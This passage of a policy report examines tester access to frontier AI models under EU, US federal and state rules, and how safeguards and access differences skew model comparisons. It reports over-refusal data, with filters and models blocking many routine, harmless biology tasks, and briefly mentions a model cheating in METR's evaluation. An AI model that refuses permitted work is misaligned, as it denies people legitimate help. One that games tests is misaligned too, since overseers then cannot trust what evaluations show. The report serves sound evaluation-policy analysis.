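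The Code asks for access to continue after release. Companies should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both where available. Companies have to publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to train on the testers' prompts or results without permission, which would address much of ARC Prize's concern about keeping its questions secret.

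The rules for testing after release protect publication too. A company can't sue evaluators or cut off their accounts for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided they act responsibly and follow its disclosure procedure. The procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself make the risk worse. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and the maximum delay is far shorter than the two years of confidentiality in OpenAI's researcher agreement. But because the protections belong to the rules on monitoring after release, they might not override a contract that covers an earlier checkpoint.

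Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand access to a model, a power the US and British institutes lack. It can do this if a developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether it has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. The access can be through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but other independent testers get no access this way. A developer that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

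### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, government testing of models before release is voluntary for developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

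The order's 30 days is a maximum, while the EU's 20 business days is a recommended minimum. The two periods are almost the same length, since 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days, but a developer could give the US government only three days and still be within the order's terms. The order also doesn't specify which version the government should get, and a test of the safeguarded product could badly underestimate the hacking ability that the NSA wants to measure.

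The order offers independent testers almost nothing. Trusted partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The order doesn't require audits, and it rules out using this part of its text to create a mandatory licence for new models. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the tests are classified and the government's access comes with nondisclosure terms.

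Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. The vetting would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That leaves out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order because the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. With no outside check, an error in the test could go unnoticed. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and skilled staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu also proposes that the government publish its criteria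 for choosing trusted partners.

That would be a clear improvement, since a classified test needs reviewers who can see it. But the reviewers would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because many of these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The public would also still have to take the result on trust unless the government published a summary.

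### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a separate accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

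The accord had no dates until December. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place, so some auditors may start work before they have a settled standard to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

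The auditor judges whether the company's controls work, which is different from measuring what a model can do. A good audit might show that a company reliably runs its biology tests before each launch without showing whether those tests work well. The results go to the board committee, and the four commitments don't include publishing them. The accord could therefore lead to much more outside scrutiny without giving readers any new evidence. Some companies may say that the embedded evaluators they have already invited meet the commitment, since the wording allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

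### California, New York and Illinois

State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum, so a company could report that it used no outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law requires a company to commission an audit or give an outsider access to a model.

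SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only some employees of the developer, so they don't protect an independent tester who publishes an unwelcome result. The law may still make testers' results more useful, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company announced that its safeguards reliably blocked help with biological weapons and an outsider showed through the public endpoint that they didn't, the state would have a reason to investigate.

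Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors need some access to the company to do this work, but the requirement doesn't help testers the company hasn't hired. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in about six months, so a yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to testing each model before people use it.

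## Can results obtained with different access be compared?

A tester who compares models from several developers will often have a helpful-only version of one and an ordinary account for another. If the helpful-only model scores higher, it may be more capable, or safeguards may have blocked questions the other model could have answered.

Call the helpful-only model A and the one at the public endpoint B. If the tester counts B's blocked questions as failures, then

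measured gap = A's true lead over B + correct answers that B lost to its safeguards

with everything in percentage points. The last term can't be negative, so this mix of access makes A look better than it should.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a test has 70 software questions and 30 virology questions. Model A, tested in a helpful-only version, gets 45 software questions and 25 virology questions right, for a score of 70%. Model B gets 56 software questions right, but its classifier blocks all the virology questions, so it scores 56%, 14 points below A.

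If the tester removes the virology questions for both models, the ranking reverses, with B scoring 80% (56 out of 70) and A scoring 64% (45 out of 70).

Neither ranking shows which model is more capable on the whole test. If B would have got 20 of the virology questions right, its unblocked score would be 76%, six points above A's. A's measured lead of 14 points would then be the 20 points B lost to blocking minus B's true lead of six. If B would have got only 10 right, its unblocked score would be 66%, and A would still be ahead. The tester knows only that B's unblocked score is between 56% and 86%, a range that includes A's 70%.

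The same mismatch makes A look less safe than B. A gave 25 correct virology answers and B gave none, but A's public version might also have blocked all 30 questions.

### Refusals at nineteen endpoints

This matters more because developers' safeguards differ enormously in which questions they block. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each: one about an ordinary human protein, one about a protein from a serious pathogen, and one about a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, sent all 141 prompts five times to each of 19 models in May 2026. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model.

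| Model | Refusals, human proteins | Refusals, most dangerous proteins | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

The odds of a refusal were 21 times higher with Anthropic's four models than with the others, after allowing for the type of task and its risk. If other models refuse a prompt 10% of the time, Anthropic's would refuse it about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because the study covered so few models, and its widest confidence interval would put the rate anywhere from 39% to 90%.

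Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, meaning everything between the customer's request and the answer, rather than to the weights alone. They note that 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals have the same reason code, "safety policy". That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring rules automatically assigned this code to some responses that a filter had blocked.

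Two other results more convincingly suggest a filter that works largely independently of the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts by majority vote, which would be surprising if each model produced its own refusals. When the researchers tried four other system-prompt conditions on a smaller set of prompts, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87 points. Measuring the filter's effect directly would require running the same Claude model with the filter off.

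Even a comparison of one developer's models can go wrong in this way. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, nearly all of them about human proteins, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. A capability test that used these prompts and counted refusals as failures could make the newer model look worse at protein design, regardless of its actual ability.

### The same models two months later

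*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers. The BioTIER benchmark, made by SecureBio, has 398 high-risk biology prompts that a model should refuse for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the high-risk prompts. On July 2, the researchers retested four models that they had first tested in May.

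| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini was almost 35 points behind Grok in May and more than five points ahead in July. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from the API, and in July nearly all of them did, so Google had apparently added a filter. The models' willingness to answer the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Testers using the same prompts and the same kind of account can therefore reach opposite conclusions about two models if they test in different months.

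It is unclear why Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the prompts in RefusalBench, which includes many harmless tasks, but less than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. The two benchmarks use different prompts and score empty answers differently. Kimi's weights are also public, so different companies can host the model and add their own filters.

### Filters that act before the model reasons

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals by a filter separately from refusals by the model. The benchmark, from the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. In one of the fictional tasks, a harmless-looking request to produce a protein comes with a file containing a toxin's sequence.

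Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Because only 60% of the tasks reached the model, it refused about 7% of those it received.

The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. The filter again blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model rejected another 20%, or a third of those it received. Wintermute and colleagues excluded refused runs that contained no judgement from the pass rates. The models' pass rates can therefore cover different sets of tasks, which makes them a poor basis for ranking the models' judgement.

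To separate the two kinds of refusal, testers must also recognise each provider's blocks. Wintermute and colleagues list the signals they used for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic but not for Google, so they may have separated refusals less reliably for Gemini.

The makers of these benchmarks have different interests. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". SecureBio works to prevent biological misuse, and several AI firms helped fund BioTIER, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in its design or analysis. These interests probably affect which prompts a benchmark treats as legitimate more than they affect the counts.

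LatchBio's test of Fable 5.1 shows that using the same harness for every model doesn't make the conditions equal. Fable 5.1 refused more often in the Pi harness than in Claude Code on every benchmark. In LatchBio's earlier test of Claude Opus 5, that model refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Comparing the two models in either harness would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

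LatchBio could still compare the two models on individual tasks that both had attempted. In one, the models had to count structural variants (large changes in a genome) using a tool whose default setting included changes too small to qualify. Fable 5.1 corrected the setting and Opus 5 did not. The comparison is fair for that task, but LatchBio chose its examples to illustrate Fable 5.1's improvements, so they don't show how often Opus 5 did better.

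### What a refusal rate shows

A refusal rate measures how a product responded to a particular set of prompts during the test, not what the model can do. BioTIER counts a response as an answer if it contains the substance the user asked for, even if the details are wrong or incomplete. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered about 94% of the high-risk prompts, but some of its answers may have been useless. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the answer rate as an upper limit on access to information. They also didn't try jailbreaks, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

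A high refusal rate also does not mean that a model refuses the right prompts. Weidener and colleagues use a measure called Youden's J, which is the difference between a model's refusal rates for the most dangerous proteins and for human proteins. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts in RefusalBench but hardly distinguished between the two groups. Grok 4.20 was only seventh by overall refusal rate but had the largest difference.

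Youden's J depends on which prompts a model should refuse. In the main test, the prompts about the most dangerous proteins gave a plausible research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't obviously right. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of them and ranked eighth by this measure. But it refused 96% of the time on 15 separate prompts that explicitly aimed at harm, and it ranked second when those were used as the dangerous set instead.

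Rankings also depend on which models the tester includes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam second in both of BioTIER's high-risk categories, with refusal rates of 62.9% and 67.3%, or about 64.5% of the 398 prompts in the two categories combined. In SecureBio's own first round of tests, at least 15 models refused a larger share.

Refusals can vary with the language of the prompt. CAISI found the earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

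### METR's time horizons

METR's graph of time horizons is probably the best-known comparison of models across developers, and it combines several kinds of access.

| Models | How METR reached them | Where readers can find this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | An early version, in a limited window | The word "early" beside the model's name |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Checkpoints before release | METR's separate report on the model |
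| Open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking | An outside host with zero data retention | METR's general description of its method |

METR describes the different set-ups in general terms but doesn't state what access it had to each model. It also chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. This is sensible if the aim is to show each model at its best, but it means the models didn't all work with the same tools.

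Safeguards probably had little effect on the older scores, because most of the tasks involve software or machine learning. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on ordinary software repairs. Safeguards could affect newer models' scores more, because METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, which recent classifiers are more likely to block.

Scoring rules can matter even more than access, as they did when METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR's report on that model began by stating that METR had access to the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought. A similar note beside every point on the graph would show readers which comparisons mix different kinds of access.

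METR also warns that the graph isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, the graph had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, so a developer's highest point on it might not have been its best model. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. Customers could use these models, but the label "public" alone doesn't show whether any filters were off during the tests.

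### Chinese and American models

In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested US and Chinese models with different kinds of access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the institutes tested closed US models without the system-level safeguards used in the public versions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, kept its own safeguards, but these didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

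Kimi K3 did much worse than the best US models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, it never ran arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

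The access was formally unequal, but it made the capability comparison fairer because safeguards did little to limit the performance of either side's models. The US models may still have refused some tasks, since they presumably kept their refusal training. If so, the true capability gap would be larger than the measured one.

A test of the public versions could have produced the opposite ranking, because classifiers might have blocked most of the US models' attempts and left Kimi K3 ahead. That ranking would be useful for judging which product gives a member of the public the most help with an attack, but badly misleading about which country's developers have the more capable models.

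The joint report is less clear about Kimi K3's own set-up. The institutes ran only selected tests on the model because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't explain. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates used more tasks from more areas. On their scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. Kimi K3's wider confidence interval allows for the smaller number of tasks, but it may not allow for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually weak at writing exploits and better at other kinds of attack.

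Access also affects estimates of how many months some models lag behind others. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, while SecureBio puts open-weight models generally around four months behind. The two figures cover different models and probably different tests, so they needn't conflict. But if safeguards lower the closed models' scores, the open models' lag will look shorter than it is.

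### Four ways to make comparisons fairer

Testing every model through its public endpoint is cheapest, and anyone can repeat the tests. It suits buyers, who will use the models that way. But even when testers have the same kind of access to every model, safeguards still affect the results, as the refusal rates in RefusalBench show.

Testing every model without safeguards is better for measuring capability, but it needs the cooperation of every developer with a closed model, and any that refuses will be missing from the comparison. The tester also has to use the same kind of version for every model, either helpful-only or with only the filters off. GPT-5's lower helpful-only scores suggest that even helpful-only models aren't perfectly comparable.

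Testers can avoid choosing between these approaches by reporting both kinds of score. Suppose the tester in the earlier example later gets a helpful-only version of B and also tries A's public version, which blocks all the virology questions.

| | Helpful-only version | Public endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 45% |
| Model B | 76% | 56% |

B is ahead in both columns. A came first in the original comparison only because its score was from one column and B's was from the other. A tester who can't fill in all four cells should leave the missing ones blank and compare scores only within a column.

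Testers can publish bounds without permission from developers, as long as they count the blocked questions. But many comparisons will have no winner. If B answered 56 of 100 questions correctly, it would be certain to trail A's 70% only if its safeguards had blocked fewer than 14. Bounds therefore work well for software tests with few blocked questions but badly for virology or hacking tests, where readers most want an answer.

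Testers can also compare models on only the questions that no model's safeguards blocked, but with many models this can leave very few. If each of ten models independently blocked a random 10% of questions, about 35% would remain (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Real blocks overlap more. Marshall and colleagues found that more cautious models refused most of the prompts that less cautious ones did, plus others, so the strictest model largely determines which questions remain. On LatchBio's therapeutics benchmark, including Fable 5.1 would leave at most 7 of the 100 tasks.

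Testers with ordinary accounts usually do best to report public scores together with bounds and a comparison on the shared questions. Testers with deeper access should report both versions where they can. If they have helpful-only access to just one developer's model, they can still publish its score, but they shouldn't rank it against other companies' public products.

### What readers need to know

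Access can differ between models, so a sentence about "API access" in the methods section isn't enough. For each model, a comparison should report the usual dates, hosts, settings and fallbacks, along with the following details.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version tested: public, early checkpoint, filters off or helpful-only | Shows which scores belong in the same column |
| Number of blocked questions in each subject, with filter blocks and model refusals separate | Allows readers to calculate bounds and see which abilities the test missed |
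| What counted as a refusal, and how refusals affected the score | Allows readers to recalculate the ranking under another rule |
| Models left out, and why | Shows whether a missing score reflects a refusal of access, a lack of time or the tester's choice |

The definition of a refusal needs particular care. Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals and empty or off-topic responses in their methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in their results section. The choice hardly affects the refusal rates of the models at the top of their table. But GPT-5.4 Mini gave indirect refusals to 14.9% of the most dangerous prompts and empty or off-topic responses to only 3.8%, so its refusal rate on those prompts is 31.0% by the definition in the methods section and 42.1% by the one in the results section.

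Testers should also publish each model's result on every question, marked as correct, wrong, refused or blocked. They can identify the questions by number to keep the test secret. Readers could then remove the same questions for every model and check whether the ranking changes.
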